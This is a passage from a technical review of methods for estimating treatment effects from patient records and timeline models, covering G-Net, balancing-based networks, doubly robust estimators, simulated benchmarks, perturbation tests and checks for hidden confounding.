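In *G-Net*, Li, Shahn and colleagues (2020) used CVSim, a program that models the heart and blood vessels with differential equations. They drew each virtual patient's blood volume, heart rate and other inputs at random, then ran the program for 64 steps. At each step, a patient had a 5% chance of a crisis, either sepsis or blood loss. Virtual doctors gave fluids or a vasopressor, and were more likely to do so when the patient's arterial and central venous pressure were lower.

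The team generated 10,000 patients under these habits to develop the model. In 500 new patients, the doctors kept the same habits until step 34, then switched either to a fixed rule that linked the dose to blood pressure or to no treatment. The model received the first part of each record and forecast the rest under the new plan.

Li and colleagues hid the patients' randomly drawn inputs from the model, but this did not cause confounding because the virtual doctors responded only to the two pressures, and the model received both. Exchangeability therefore holds by design in this test.

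### Simulating forward under a plan

G-Net, the model in that test, runs the g-formula with neural networks. At each step it predicts the patient's measurements in groups, using the earlier groups to predict the later ones, and treats the outcome as one of the measurements. The program then applies the plan to the simulated values, for example by giving half a litre of fluid if the arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, and goes to the next step. The forecast is the average of 100 rollouts.

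G-Net's simulation is nearly the same as a timeline model's rollout with fixed treatments. G-Net also explicitly separates treatments from measurements, uses regular time steps in which the measurements come before the treatment, and follows a plan that covers every treatment. A researcher can add the separation and the plan to a trained timeline model, but the entries must already be in the right order in the training data.

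G-Net predicts the average of a continuous measurement and adds one of its past errors, drawn at random, which assumes that errors are the same size in stable and unstable patients. Timeline models do not need that assumption because they give a probability to every bin of values.

G-Net's simulated futures were too similar. In every version of the model, ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it less often. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to running the rollouts as if the fitted network were exactly right. They suggest switching off random parts of the network in each rollout, so that the spread also reflects uncertainty about the network. Timeline models, whose rollouts also come from a single trained network, have the same problem.

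*G-Transformer* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaced G-Net's recurrent networks with transformers and repeated the CVSim test with 12,000 patients for development and 1,000 for testing under each plan. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical forecasting error, for the average patient and for individuals.

| Model | Average, plan 1 | Average, plan 2 | Individual, plan 1 | Individual, plan 2 |
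|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Transformer | 0.576 | 1.323 | 1.473 | 1.694 |
| Linear models in the g-formula | 0.255 | 0.442 | 1.103 | 1.307 |
| G-Net | 0.066 | 0.329 | 1.020 | 1.220 |
| G-Transformer | 0.055 | 0.299 | 1.019 | 1.210 |

A simple linear version of the g-formula beat the Causal Transformer, which does not use the g-formula. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Causal Transformer was designed for plans that are fixed in advance and Xiong and colleagues had to modify it to follow rules that depend on the patient.

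G-Transformer's error for the average patient was about a tenth of the Causal Transformer's under plan 1, but its error for individuals was only about 30% lower. Much of the remaining individual error probably comes from chance, since no model can predict when a virtual patient will start to bleed.

### Reweighting the patients

Recurrent marginal structural networks (RMSNs), introduced in 2018, keep the forecasting network but weight each patient differently in training. The weight is the inverse of the estimated probability that doctors would have chosen the treatment the patient received.

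The invented hospital from earlier in the report shows why this weighting works. Doctors there treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each treated mild patient as 1/0.2 = 5. There were 96 deaths among treated severe patients and 6 among treated mild ones, which gives 96 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 150 deaths in a weighted population of 1,000. That is a risk of 15%, the correct answer. A timeline model already estimates these treatment probabilities, because it predicts prescriptions, but it is not trained with them as weights.

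The weights multiply over the steps of a plan. If doctors make the planned choice 20% of the time at each of five steps, a patient who followed the whole plan counts as 3,125 people, and the estimate depends on a few records. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, identify this division by tiny probabilities as the method's main weakness. Li and colleagues add that RMSNs can evaluate "one litre an hour for three hours" but not "one litre whenever blood pressure is below 65".

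### Networks that cannot guess the treatment

The counterfactual recurrent network (CRN), from 2020, and the Causal Transformer, from 2022, compress the patient's history into a list of numbers, called a representation. Another part of each network tries to guess from the representation which treatment the doctor chose. Training favours representations that forecast the outcome well but make the treatment hard to guess. The CRN does this by reversing the training signal from the guessing part, and the Causal Transformer by pushing the guesses towards equal odds for every treatment. Ordinary training of a timeline model favours representations that make the treatment easier to guess, because the model scores better when it predicts prescriptions correctly.

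The argument is that the network can compare treated and untreated patients fairly if their representations are similar. *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (2020), which introduced the CRN, claims that such representations "remove the bias from time-varying confounders".

In the invented hospital, balancing would restore the bias. Severity predicts treatment there, so a representation that contains severity makes the treatment easier to guess. Balancing trains the network to make the treatment hard to guess. If this training succeeds completely, the representation loses severity, and the network returns the raw comparison, in which the drug looks harmful. According to Hess and colleagues, researchers originally designed balancing to reduce noise in estimates from small samples, not to remove confounding. They conclude that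 the CRN and the Causal Transformer would remain biased with unlimited data.

Plans with several steps cause a further problem, which affects any network that forecasts directly from today's history and a list of future treatments:

E[Y(a₁, a₂) | H] ≠ E[Y | H, A₁ = a₁, A₂ = a₂]

The left side is the average outcome if everyone with history H followed the plan, and the right side is the average among those who did follow it. In the earlier example of treatment-confounder feedback, for fluids without a vasopressor, the left side is 22% and the right side is 11.8%, because doctors mostly withheld the vasopressor from patients whose blood pressure had recovered. That recovery happened after the forecast began, so it is not in H, and adjusting for H cannot correct for it.

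Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, trained the CRN and the Causal Transformer without balancing and compared them with the originals. On semi-simulated intensive care data, the Causal Transformer's error six steps ahead was 0.79 with balancing and 0.75 without it, and the CRN's was 1.13 with balancing and 1.01 without it. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but in most of the tests balancing either made no difference or made the forecasts worse.

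They also tried to reconstruct patients' original measurements from the representations. When treatment depended strongly on the patient's condition, reconstruction from the balanced version failed, while the unbalanced version kept the information, as expected from the argument about severity.

Some researchers still use balancing. *CAETC* (2026) adds a training step that encourages the representation to preserve the patient's history. This reduces the loss of information but conflicts with the original aim of hiding the treatment, because in the invented hospital no representation can do that and also preserve severity.

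### Working backwards from the outcome

Newer methods keep the g-formula but avoid simulating every measurement. Hess and colleagues point out that G-Net and G-Transformer must learn the whole distribution of every measurement at every future step, even when the question concerns only one outcome. Their IGC-Net starts at the last decision and works backwards.

For the plan of fluids without a vasopressor, IGC-Net would first learn the risk of death among patients who received no vasopressor, which is 50% with low blood pressure and 10% with normal pressure. It would then assign these risks to everyone who had fluids, including those who also received a vasopressor. After fluids, 30% of patients have low pressure, so the average risk is 22%, which is correct. The network never has to simulate a blood pressure.

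The training targets of this efficient method depend on the outcome, the plan and the time horizon, so a new question may require new training. One training run of a timeline model is enough to answer many questions, but each answer depends on thousands of learned factors, most of which have little to do with the question.

Garriga, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoGen*, extend the backward method from averages to whole distributions. Instead of passing an average risk back from one step to the previous one, OrthoGen passes back simulated outcomes. A doctor could then ask for the chance that a tumour will exceed a certain size as well as its expected size. OrthoGen also combines the g-formula with inverse weighting, in a correction that statisticians call doubly robust. For a single treatment and an average risk, the correction is

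estimate = average of [forecast + (T / p) × (outcome − forecast)]

Here T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, p is the patient's probability of treatment, and the forecast is the predicted risk with the drug. If the forecast ignores severity and gives every patient in the invented hospital a 23.2% risk of death with the drug, but the treatment probabilities are correct, the second term lowers the average by 8.2 points, to the correct 15%. If the forecasts are right and the probabilities are wrong, the second term averages zero, so the estimate is still correct. But if the hospital doesn't record severity, both the forecasts and the probabilities are wrong, and the estimate stays at 23.2%.

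Garriga and colleagues report that OrthoGen outperformed the existing generative method, which uses only weighting. Part of the underlying theory comes from *GDR-Learners* (Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2025), which covers the case of a single decision. The paper also describes a simpler approach, the plug-in learner, which learns the outcomes of patients who received a treatment and applies them to everyone. An ordinary timeline model works this way. Even when the record contains every confounder, a plug-in model with limited capacity is fitted most closely to the kind of patient who usually gets the treatment. In the invented hospital, 73% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 40% of all patients, so the forecasts for treated mild patients would probably be the least accurate.

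### High blood pressure with and without drugs

In September 2026, Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues tested EHRFlow, a relative of timeline models, on simulated patients for whom both futures were known (*Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*). EHRFlow compresses each day's record into a list of numbers, learns how those numbers tend to change for patients with a given history, and projects the change over the requested number of days, rather than generating the future entry by entry.

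The team used Synthea, a program that produces medical records from hand-written clinical rules. They simulated 20,000 people aged 40 to 90, then simulated the same people again from the same random starting states with blood pressure drugs suppressed. The outcome was the last systolic reading in the five years after the first prescription. Among the 19,618 people with readings in both versions, the drugs lowered this reading by an average of 20.48 mmHg.

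EHRFlow received a label that showed whether each record came from the version with drugs or the one without. The team hid the label in a tenth of the training examples, so the model also learned to forecast without it. To simulate treatment, they combined the two forecasts of how the patient's numbers would move:

movement = unlabelled + w × (labelled − unlabelled)

A weight w above 1 exaggerates the label's influence. The team tried 14 weights and, without using the true effect, kept the one that best forecast the readings patients had in their own version of the simulation.

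The matched setting included both versions of each patient, while the split-arm setting included only one, chosen using a scrambled form of the patient's ID number. The table shows two versions of EHRFlow, which differ in how they draw the path between a patient's known states. "Plain difference" is the effect the paper labels "observed", apparently the simple difference between the two groups' readings.

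| Version and setting | Plain difference (mmHg) | Simulated effect (mmHg) | Error of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process paths, matched | −23.20 | −19.42 | 1.06 |
| Gaussian-process paths, split-arm | −22.58 | −18.41 | 2.07 |
| Spline paths, matched | −23.20 | −18.83 | 1.65 |
| Spline paths, split-arm | −22.58 | −20.41 | 0.07 |

The error of 0.07 is for the average of ten training runs. The results of single runs had a standard deviation of 1.72, so the small error does not show that a single run is accurate. Training on matched data, which contain both futures of each patient, helped one version of EHRFlow and hurt the other, so there is no clear evidence that matching improves the estimate. This is mildly encouraging, since no hospital could supply such data.

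The split-arm setting is more realistic, but it is still a randomised trial, because an identification number is unrelated to how ill someone is. The simple difference between the groups was within 2.1 mmHg of the truth, about as close as the least accurate simulation. The experiment therefore tests whether EHRFlow can learn and reproduce an effect that is plainly visible in the data, but not whether it can separate that effect from doctors' reasons for prescribing.

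Confounding would make the task much harder. Suppose half the patients would reach 150 mmHg without the drug and the other half 130, the drug lowers pressure by 20, and doctors treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Treated patients then average 126 mmHg and untreated patients 134, a difference of −8, although the drug's true effect is −20. If the record did not contain the starting pressure, choosing w by how well it forecasts recorded readings would favour a weight that reproduced the difference of −8.

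Synthea's rules prescribe a drug to every patient with high blood pressure, so positivity fails completely in its ordinary records and they could not have answered the question. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues therefore had to suppress the prescriptions. They call the experiment a "controlled proof of concept" and say that it is not evidence of estimating causal effects from observational data.

### How the designer's choices pick the winner

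The most widely used test in this field simulates tumour growth under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Virtual doctors choose treatments based on tumour size, and a parameter, γ (gamma), sets how strongly size influences their choices. Huang and colleagues ran the same methods at three settings of γ. The table gives the RMSE of predictions five steps ahead.

| Method | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
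| Causal Transformer | 0.83 | 1.04 | 7.49 |
| Causal Transformer, no balancing | 0.81 | 0.97 | 5.08 |
| CRN | 0.82 | 1.69 | 7.33 |
| CRN, no balancing | 0.79 | 0.96 | 7.73 |
| RMSN | 1.11 | 1.33 | 5.13 |
| G-Net | 1.26 | 1.31 | 5.47 |
| Linear marginal structural model | 2.31 | 2.92 | 4.62 |

The last and oldest method in the table, a weighted linear regression from 2000, was the worst at γ = 1 and the best at γ = 10. The results at γ = 1 favor plain forecasters, so the recommended method depends on which value of γ is reported. The results at γ = 10 also varied by roughly 1.5 to 3 units between training runs, so the ranking there is uncertain.

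As an invented example of what γ does, suppose the chance of treatment is 1/(1 + e^(−γx)), where x is 0.3 for a large tumour and −0.3 for a small one. At γ = 1, doctors treat 57% of large tumours and 43% of small ones. At γ = 10, they treat 95% and 5%. The chance that a patient whose tumour stays small is treated five times in a row falls from about 1 in 70 to about 1 in 4 million. With 10,000 training patients, every method has to extrapolate to such cases, so a test at γ = 10 measures how well a method extrapolates as much as how well it adjusts for confounding. In another of Huang and colleagues' comparisons at γ = 10, the Causal Transformer's error was 3.83, while picking a past outcome at random gave an error of 1.84.

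*Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) addresses this problem by giving more weight to patients who could plausibly have received either option. This makes the estimates more stable, but they are least informative about patients whom doctors almost always treat the same way.

The choice of treatment plan also matters. Xiong and colleagues used the tumour simulator with four plans over the last four steps, and reported errors as percentages of the largest possible tumour volume.

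| Plan | RMSN | CRN | G-Net | Causal Transformer | G-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.68 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Radiotherapy | 5.15 | 4.92 | 3.11 | 3.35 | 2.54 |
| Chemotherapy | 1.47 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| Both | 3.48 | 3.96 | 2.15 | 7.90 | 1.79 |

The Causal Transformer was the best model for chemotherapy alone and by far the worst for the combination. G-Net beat the CRN under all four plans here, but did worse than it in Huang and colleagues' results at γ = 1. The studies used the same simulator, so the difference must come from the settings, the plans or how each team trained the models.

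Designers also decide how long the confounding lasts. In another simulator by Huang and colleagues, the measurements of treated and untreated patients differed clearly at steps 1 and 4 but much less at steps 8 and 16. A test that scored only the later steps would have made adjustment look unnecessary.

The most important choice in designing these tests is whether to hide any of the confounding. In both CVSim and the tumour simulator, the data include everything that the virtual doctors respond to, so these tests favour methods that adjust for the recorded variables. A researcher could easily hide some of the confounding by deleting central venous pressure from the CVSim training data while the virtual doctors continued to act on it. Every method in the tables would then be biased in a way that more data could not fix. The sepsis simulator described earlier is a rare example of a test with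 hidden confounding.

In the five smaller simulators of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, treatment depends on an underlying severity that the model receives only through noisy laboratory values and coarse diagnosis codes. These simulators could have tested estimates of treatment effects when severity is partly hidden, but the team used them to score forecasts and the recovery of severity instead.

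### The case for simulated tests

A simulated test is easier than a hospital in almost every respect. The data are clean, the doctors follow a known rule, and usually everything they act on is recorded. If a method gets the wrong answer under these conditions, there is no reason to trust it on real records, where nobody can check the answer. Comparisons with matched cohorts cannot reject a method as firmly, because the cohorts can share the model's bias. The finding that removing the balancing step did not reduce accuracy in simulated patients was strong evidence against the claims made for that step.

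Success on simulated patients is weaker evidence than failure. It shows that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, and the simulator was designed to satisfy them. A perfect score on CVSim is no evidence that a hospital's records meet those assumptions.

A simulated test would add to the published evaluations of Foresight, ETHOS, Delphi-2M and Comet described earlier, which are forecasting tests. A team could translate CVSim's output into record entries, train a small timeline model on simulated patients treated according to doctors' usual habits, force a different treatment plan, and compare the rollouts with the true futures under that plan. This would show whether coarse bins, the order of entries or errors that build up over a long rollout distort the answer even when the data include all the doctors' reasons for their treatment choices. Repeating the test at several strengths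 of confounding, with and without one of those reasons deleted from the data, would show how quickly the error grows. These results would be more useful than a single score because a hospital does not know which of the tested conditions matches its own records.

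## Does the model respond sensibly when its input is changed?

A perturbation test needs only a trained model, whereas a test on simulated patients needs a simulator whose rules the researcher knows. The researcher changes something in a patient's record, such as a drug dose, runs the model again and compares the two forecasts. The researcher doesn't need to know the true effect of the change, so the test works on any hospital's model. A model that forecasts the same blood pressure with and without a vasopressor isn't suitable for studying vasopressors. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a forecast can change in the right direction and still be far from the drug's true effect.

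### Forecasts that hardly depend on the dose

In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) ran an early test of this kind on 33,779 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. They trained 81 transformers to forecast changes in sepsis patients' severity scores over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the patient's measurements and the doses of fluids and vasopressors given over those hours, some only the measurements, and some only the doses. At test time, they gave each model the true doses, zeros, doses shuffled at random, or the average dose for everyone.

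Forecast errors with true, zero and shuffled doses differed by at most 0.05 standard deviations for two of the scores and 0.1 for the third, SOFA, which grades the failure of six organ systems. Models trained without doses forecast about as well as those trained with them. Only substituting the average dose made the forecasts clearly worse, probably because few real patients receive both treatments continuously.

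One possible explanation is that doses follow so closely from the patient's condition that they add no information. Park and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the doses, but the predictions were poor, especially for fluids. Doctors did vary their treatment, so either the variation made little difference to the scores or the models failed to learn from it.

A forecaster can also predict blood pressure well without using the dose, because doctors adjust the dose to reach a target pressure. In this invented example, each unit of a vasopressor raises blood pressure by 2 mmHg, and doctors aim for 65 mmHg.

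| Patient | Pressure without the drug | Dose | Recorded pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 65 |
| C | 45 | 10 | 65 |

A model that always forecasts 65 is exactly right for all three patients. If a researcher sets patient C's dose to zero, the forecast stays at 65, although the real pressure would fall to 45. It is harder to learn the drug's effect from the records when doctors are better at hitting the target.

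Forecasting error is also an insensitive measure of whether a model uses the dose. Suppose a model has learned a drug's effect correctly, and differences in dose account for 4% of the variation left unexplained by the patient's condition. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1, the model's error is √(1 − 0.04) = 0.98 with the true doses and √(1 + 0.04) = 1.02 with shuffled ones. The gap of 0.04 would fall within the range that Park and colleagues found, so their result doesn't rule out a modest, correctly learned effect. Models trained on doses alone had almost the same error, which suggests that the models could predict little of the change in severity from any input.

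In other studies, models forecast much better when given treatments. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a benchmark built from the Boston records, reports that adding them raised a model's AUC by 0.112 in forecasting tasks that follow the patient through the stay. When Lee and colleagues removed treatments from EHR-WM, its AUC for admission to intensive care fell from 0.891 to 0.801, but its AUC for sepsis barely changed (0.786 and 0.789). Such gains are evidence that the model uses the treatment entries, but a treatment can improve a forecast merely by showing that doctors are worried.

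In *PatientWM*, Kan, Peng and colleagues (2026) found an even larger drop when they removed treatments from their model of intensive care patients. Its average precision, a score suited to rare events, fell from 0.223 to 0.086. But removing the patient's history, or all but one type of measurement, lowered the score to between 0.077 and 0.084, so the model may work badly when any major part is missing. Kan and colleagues say that the model learns the observed clinical process, not the response to an intervention.

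In *DRIFT*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful swap test, replacing each patient's hourly record of vasopressor use with another patient's and measuring how much the blood pressure forecasts worsened. Only about a fifth of the records changed, because many patients receive no vasopressor and the swap often replaced one row of zeros with another. Unchanged records may also have hidden some of the effect of shuffling in the sepsis study.

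Among forecasts where the swap changed the future treatment, the penalty was 0.21 to 0.26 mmHg larger for DRIFT than for a comparison model. DRIFT's forecasts also changed at the right time. Before the first hour in which the two treatment records differed, the changes were at most 1.1% as large as afterwards. A third model forecast less accurately than DRIFT but reacted more strongly to the swaps, and Liu and colleagues warn that a larger reaction doesn't mean a model accurately simulates another treatment.

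### Entries that never appear apart

A model may also respond oddly because the edited record describes something that never happens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention Granularity Matters*, searched 945,707 patient-hours of intensive care in MIMIC-IV for entries that depend on each other. For each entry, they divided its frequency during a treatment by its frequency overall. If a dialysis setting appears in n hours, all of them among the 40,604 hours of dialysis, the ratio is

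(n / 40,604) / (n / 945,707) = 23.29

whatever n is. Twenty settings of the dialysis machine had exactly this ratio, so none of them ever appeared without dialysis. A prompt that gives a dialysis flow rate to a patient who isn't on dialysis therefore has no precedent in these records.

Wang and colleagues describe the vasopressors and their combined dose as entries that appear only together, but doctors often give one vasopressor without the others. Wang and colleagues also defined hours of blood pressure treatment as those with an arterial line or any of seven drugs, so none of the seven could appear outside those hours. The combined dose expresses all the vasopressors as an equivalent amount of norepinephrine. It was not part of the definition, so its absence outside those hours is the informative finding.

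The audit led to two rules for editing a record. Researchers should change entries together if they only occur together, and they should recompute any value derived from an entry they edit. Suppose a patient receives norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min and vasopressin at 0.04 units/min. A common formula multiplies the vasopressin rate by 2.5 and adds the norepinephrine rate, so the combined dose is 0.10 + (2.5 × 0.04) = 0.20 µg/kg/min. If the researcher deletes the vasopressin but leaves the 0.20, the prompt contradicts itself, and the model may still forecast as if the patient were on both drugs.

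Wang and colleagues tested the first rule at 1,019 moments when doctors put a patient on a mechanical ventilator. Their model, Clin-JEPA, reads 24 hours of a patient's condition and treatments as text and predicts a list of numbers that represents the next hour. They edited each record by copying in either one ventilator setting or all the recorded ones from another patient whose previous day was very similar. The table gives the distance between the new and original predictions as a percentage of the original prediction's size. The last column adjusts for how much each edit changed the model's input.

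| Setting | Patients | One setting copied | All settings copied | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen concentration | 918 | 3.09% | 4.87% | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| Pressure kept in the lungs between breaths | 967 | 3.03% | 4.81% | 1.78 | 0.88 |
| Breaths per minute | 685 | 3.07% | 5.53% | 2.46 | 1.21 |
| Volume of each breath | 677 | 4.17% | 5.56% | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| Ventilator mode | 338 | 4.15% | 6.56% | 2.41 | 2.53 |

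The complete set of settings moved the prediction further than any single setting did, and every 95% confidence interval for the raw difference lies above zero. So the apparent strength of a treatment depends partly on how the researcher writes it into the record.

Wang and colleagues say that a larger response doesn't make the simulated alternative correct, and they limit their claim to the model's internal representation. The original record already contains the ventilation that the patient's own doctors started, so if the copied settings came from a similar patient, a good model might hardly change its forecast. The matching was also unstable. When the team ignored the last six hours before ventilation, 41% of patients got a different best match. Wang and colleagues add that single settings do occur on their own in the records, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an edit has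 no precedent.

### A coherent creatinine edit

Many tests break both rules. *DeVisE* (2025) tests medical language models on 166,731 edited admission notes, changing one vital sign or demographic detail at a time. It edits systolic and diastolic blood pressure separately, so a note could have a systolic reading below the diastolic one. *Vital Trace* (2026) simulates kidney recovery by lowering creatinine and marking its trend as stable. This keeps the value and the trend consistent, but the paper lists no change to other kidney results, and it scores only whether the predicted risk falls.

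Akagi and colleagues applied their edits independently, which they list as a limitation. Raising creatinine from 0.9 to 3.9 mg/dL for the 70-year-old man in the earlier example would affect at least the following entries.

| Entry | Coherent change |
|---|---|
| eGFR, the estimated filtration rate | Recalculate, from 64 to 13 |
| Kidney part of the SOFA score, if recorded | Recalculate, from 0 to 3 points out of 4 |
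| Urea, potassium, bicarbonate | Change together, with values from a real patient whose creatinine rose in the same way |
| Earlier creatinine results | Replace with several days of rising values |
| Kidney diagnoses, drug doses, dialysis | Remove or adjust any that doctors based on the old value, then let the model simulate new decisions |

The first two rows are arithmetic. Changing the patient's age also requires recalculating eGFR, since the formula includes age. If this man were 85 with the same creatinine, his eGFR would be 61 instead of 64.

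To set the other rows, the researcher must decide why creatinine rose. Potassium often rises when the kidneys fail, but not when a drug merely blocks the secretion of creatinine. Copying all the results from a real patient with kidney injury makes the cause kidney failure, and the simulation then more clearly describes a man whose kidneys failed over several days. But the copied results also reflect that patient's other problems. If that patient had septic shock, low bicarbonate may be due to the shock as much as to the kidneys.

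### Forcing drug effects to point the right way

A coherent edit can still produce a response in the wrong direction, as happened with insulin in FlatASCEND. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, measured how often this happens with vital signs. They set the doses to zero over the forecast period and checked whether each forecast moved in the direction pharmacology predicts, for example whether blood pressure fell when the vasopressor was removed.

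| Model | Average change in forecast | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, a general forecaster | 1.10 | 36% |
| Chronos-2, a general forecaster | 1.15 | 41% |
| Causal Transformer | 1.05 | 63% |
| PhysioWorld without its rules | 1.08 | 46% |
| PhysioWorld | 0.93 | 86% |

The general forecasters responded to the doses, but more often in the wrong direction than the right one. They would have scored highest on a test that measured only the size of the response.

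PhysioWorld, the model that Xu and colleagues built, uses 70 rules about 28 drugs. Each rule states only a direction, for example that norepinephrine raises mean blood pressure or that propofol, a sedative, lowers the breathing rate. At every step, the program runs the model once with the recorded doses and once with the doses of those drugs set to zero. The difference between the two predictions is the model's estimate of the drugs' effect. The program then applies a correction called a projection to each vital sign:

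corrected effect = s × max(s × effect, 0)

Here s is +1 if the active drugs raise the measurement according to the rules, and −1 if they lower it. If no rule applies, or if two active drugs have opposite rules, the effect is unchanged.

Suppose a patient is on norepinephrine alone, and the model forecasts a mean pressure of 62 mmHg with the dose and 66 without it. The estimated effect is −4 and s is +1, so the corrected effect is max(−4, 0) = 0 and the forecast becomes 66. If the estimated effect had been +5, the correction would not have changed the forecast. If the patient were also on propofol, which lowers blood pressure, the rules would conflict and the forecast would stay at 62. PhysioWorld applies the correction to its internal state, a list of numbers, using a learned translation into vital signs, and the corrected state feeds into the next step.

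Xu and colleagues prove that if the true effect obeys the rule, the projection never moves the estimate further from that effect. If the true effect is +12 mmHg, the correction above reduces the error from 16 to 12 mmHg, but the estimate is still badly wrong because it implies that norepinephrine has no effect on blood pressure.

To test changes in dosing practice, models were trained on the quarter of treated patients with the lowest doses and tested on the quarter with the highest, and the reverse. PhysioWorld's error was about 10% lower than that of the best competing method from outside its own family, for both vasopressors (9.42 versus 10.45) and sedatives (9.21 versus 10.28). Including tests across age groups, diseases and time periods, its error was 8% to 12% lower. A simpler version that applied the same rules only to the final forecast came close, with errors of 9.65 for vasopressors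 and 9.38 for sedatives, so most of the benefit comes from the rules themselves. Patients on high doses are usually sicker, so the dosing tests also change the kind of patient.

The strongest evidence for the rules comes from tests that replace them with bad ones. The skill score below is the fraction by which a model reduces error compared with assuming that nothing changes.

| Rules supplied | Skill under changed conditions |
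|---|---|
| All 70 correct rules | 0.198 |
| 17 of the correct rules | 0.107 |
| No rules | 0.053 |
| Half the rules reversed | 0.024 |
| All the rules reversed | −0.058 |
| Drug names shuffled among the rules | 0.066 |
| Directions estimated from the training records | 0.005 |
| Correct directions plus a range of sizes estimated from the records | 0.093 |

Reversing the rules gave worse results than using none, so the gain doesn't come merely from restricting the model. The directions estimated from the records matched pharmacology for only 48% of the 70 pairs, about as often as expected by chance. This is some of the clearest evidence that estimates from routine records can get even the direction of a drug's effect wrong.

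These scores all compare forecasts with what happened under the treatment patients received, so they test only forecasting. Both runs use the same recorded blood pressures, which the drugs had helped to produce, so the run with zero doses doesn't simulate an untreated patient. The rules cover only 13% of the measurements scored.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. If the true effect is +12 mmHg, an estimate of +1 satisfies the rule as well as +12 does. Adding sizes estimated from the records made the forecasts worse, because doctors' adjustments distort the sizes too. The method also requires that the direction already be known. Textbooks state what norepinephrine does to blood pressure, but researchers would want to use the simulation to answer questions such as whether a steroid saves lives in septic shock.

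### Counting comparable patients

Every edited prompt needs a separate check of whether the training records contain patients like the one it describes. Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, points out that a simulator gives an answer whether or not any comparable patient followed the treatment plan, and that supported and unsupported answers "look identical in the output". Cao proposes separating the histories that the data support from those they don't and reporting results for each.

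A simple check for a timeline model is to count the patients in the records who resemble the edited one. Suppose a hospital has records of 40,000 pneumonia admissions, and a researcher takes the 71-year-old woman from the first section and raises her CRP to 190 mg/L. The records might include 2,600 admissions of women aged 65 to 75, of whom 310 had a first-day CRP between 150 and 230. If only 45 of the 310 also had her normal temperature and oxygen level, the forecast is based on roughly 45 patients and whatever the model infers from less similar ones. For a question about steroids, the researcher would count treated and untreated patients separately, because 43 untreated patients and two treated ones can't support a comparison.

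The count should include only similar patients whose records contain the action being simulated. Cao's example is a patient on a weight-loss drug who has lost a lot of weight by six months and has no side effects. A researcher who counted all similar patients would find thousands, but such patients almost never stop the drug at that point, so the records can't show what stopping would do to them.

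Choosing the threshold for enough support takes judgement. Cao notes that a stricter threshold makes estimates more stable but leaves more patients whose forecasts depend on the simulator's assumptions, and suggests reporting results at several thresholds. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) keeps people with more than a 1% chance of receiving either treatment, which also changes the population the results describe. Even with this restriction, the data could not support an estimate for ten years of continuous treatment.

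Raw counts can flatter an analysis that weights patients to correct for doctors' choices. Its effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 990 patients have a weight of 1 and ten unusual patients have a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 1,990² / 100,990, or about 39. The estimate from these 1,000 patients is then about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted patients.

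A count of zero can also have two causes. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) distinguishes combinations that are missing by chance, which would appear with more data, from those that could never occur. To tell them apart, the researcher can look in a larger database or ask doctors whether a protocol rules the combination out.

The result also depends on what the researcher counts as similar. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give about a million possible combinations, so a strict definition matches nobody, while a loose one groups people who differ in important ways. Counting similar patients at the start of a rollout doesn't cover the later days, when the simulated patient's history may become rarer. Some patients counted as untreated may also have received the drug without a record of it. Fan and colleagues give incomplete documentation of treatment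 as one reason for differences between simulated treatments that the treatments did not cause.

Above all, a count can't detect a difference that nobody recorded. The data from the invented hospital that didn't record severity would pass any reasonable check of this kind, even though they make a life-saving drug look deadly.

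## Testing for hidden bias and for the effects of record-keeping

Researchers cannot prove exchangeability from records, but they can detect some violations. They can check whether a drug appears to change outcomes that it couldn't affect, and they can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce a given result. They also need to know how entries get into a record, since a model can learn as much from a doctor's decision to order a test as from the result.

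### Outcomes that a drug cannot affect

A negative control is a comparison whose true effect is zero. It is usually an outcome that the drug can't change but that has the same hidden causes as the outcome of interest. If treated and untreated patients still differ in the control outcome after adjustment, something other than the drug must be responsible.

In the invented hospital that doesn't record severity, a life-saving drug appears to raise the death rate. Suppose that severe illness there mostly reflects frailty, and that doctors diagnose cataracts in 10% of severely ill patients and 2% of mildly ill ones during their stay. The drug doesn't affect the eyes, but 73% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 14% of untreated patients, so 7.8% of treated patients and 3.1% of untreated patients get a cataract diagnosis. The drug therefore appears to cause cataracts within days,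 which is a good reason to distrust the comparison of deaths.

One control can differ by chance, so researchers use dozens. They fit a bell curve to the estimated effects on all the controls, allowing for sampling error. The centre of the curve shows the average bias, and its width shows how much the bias varies between outcomes. The expected absolute systematic error (EASE) is the average size of a bias drawn from this curve. It is measured on the logarithm of the risk ratio, so an EASE of 0.16 means estimates are typically off by about 17%. Researchers can also use the curve to shift and widen the confidence interval of the main result, a step called calibration.

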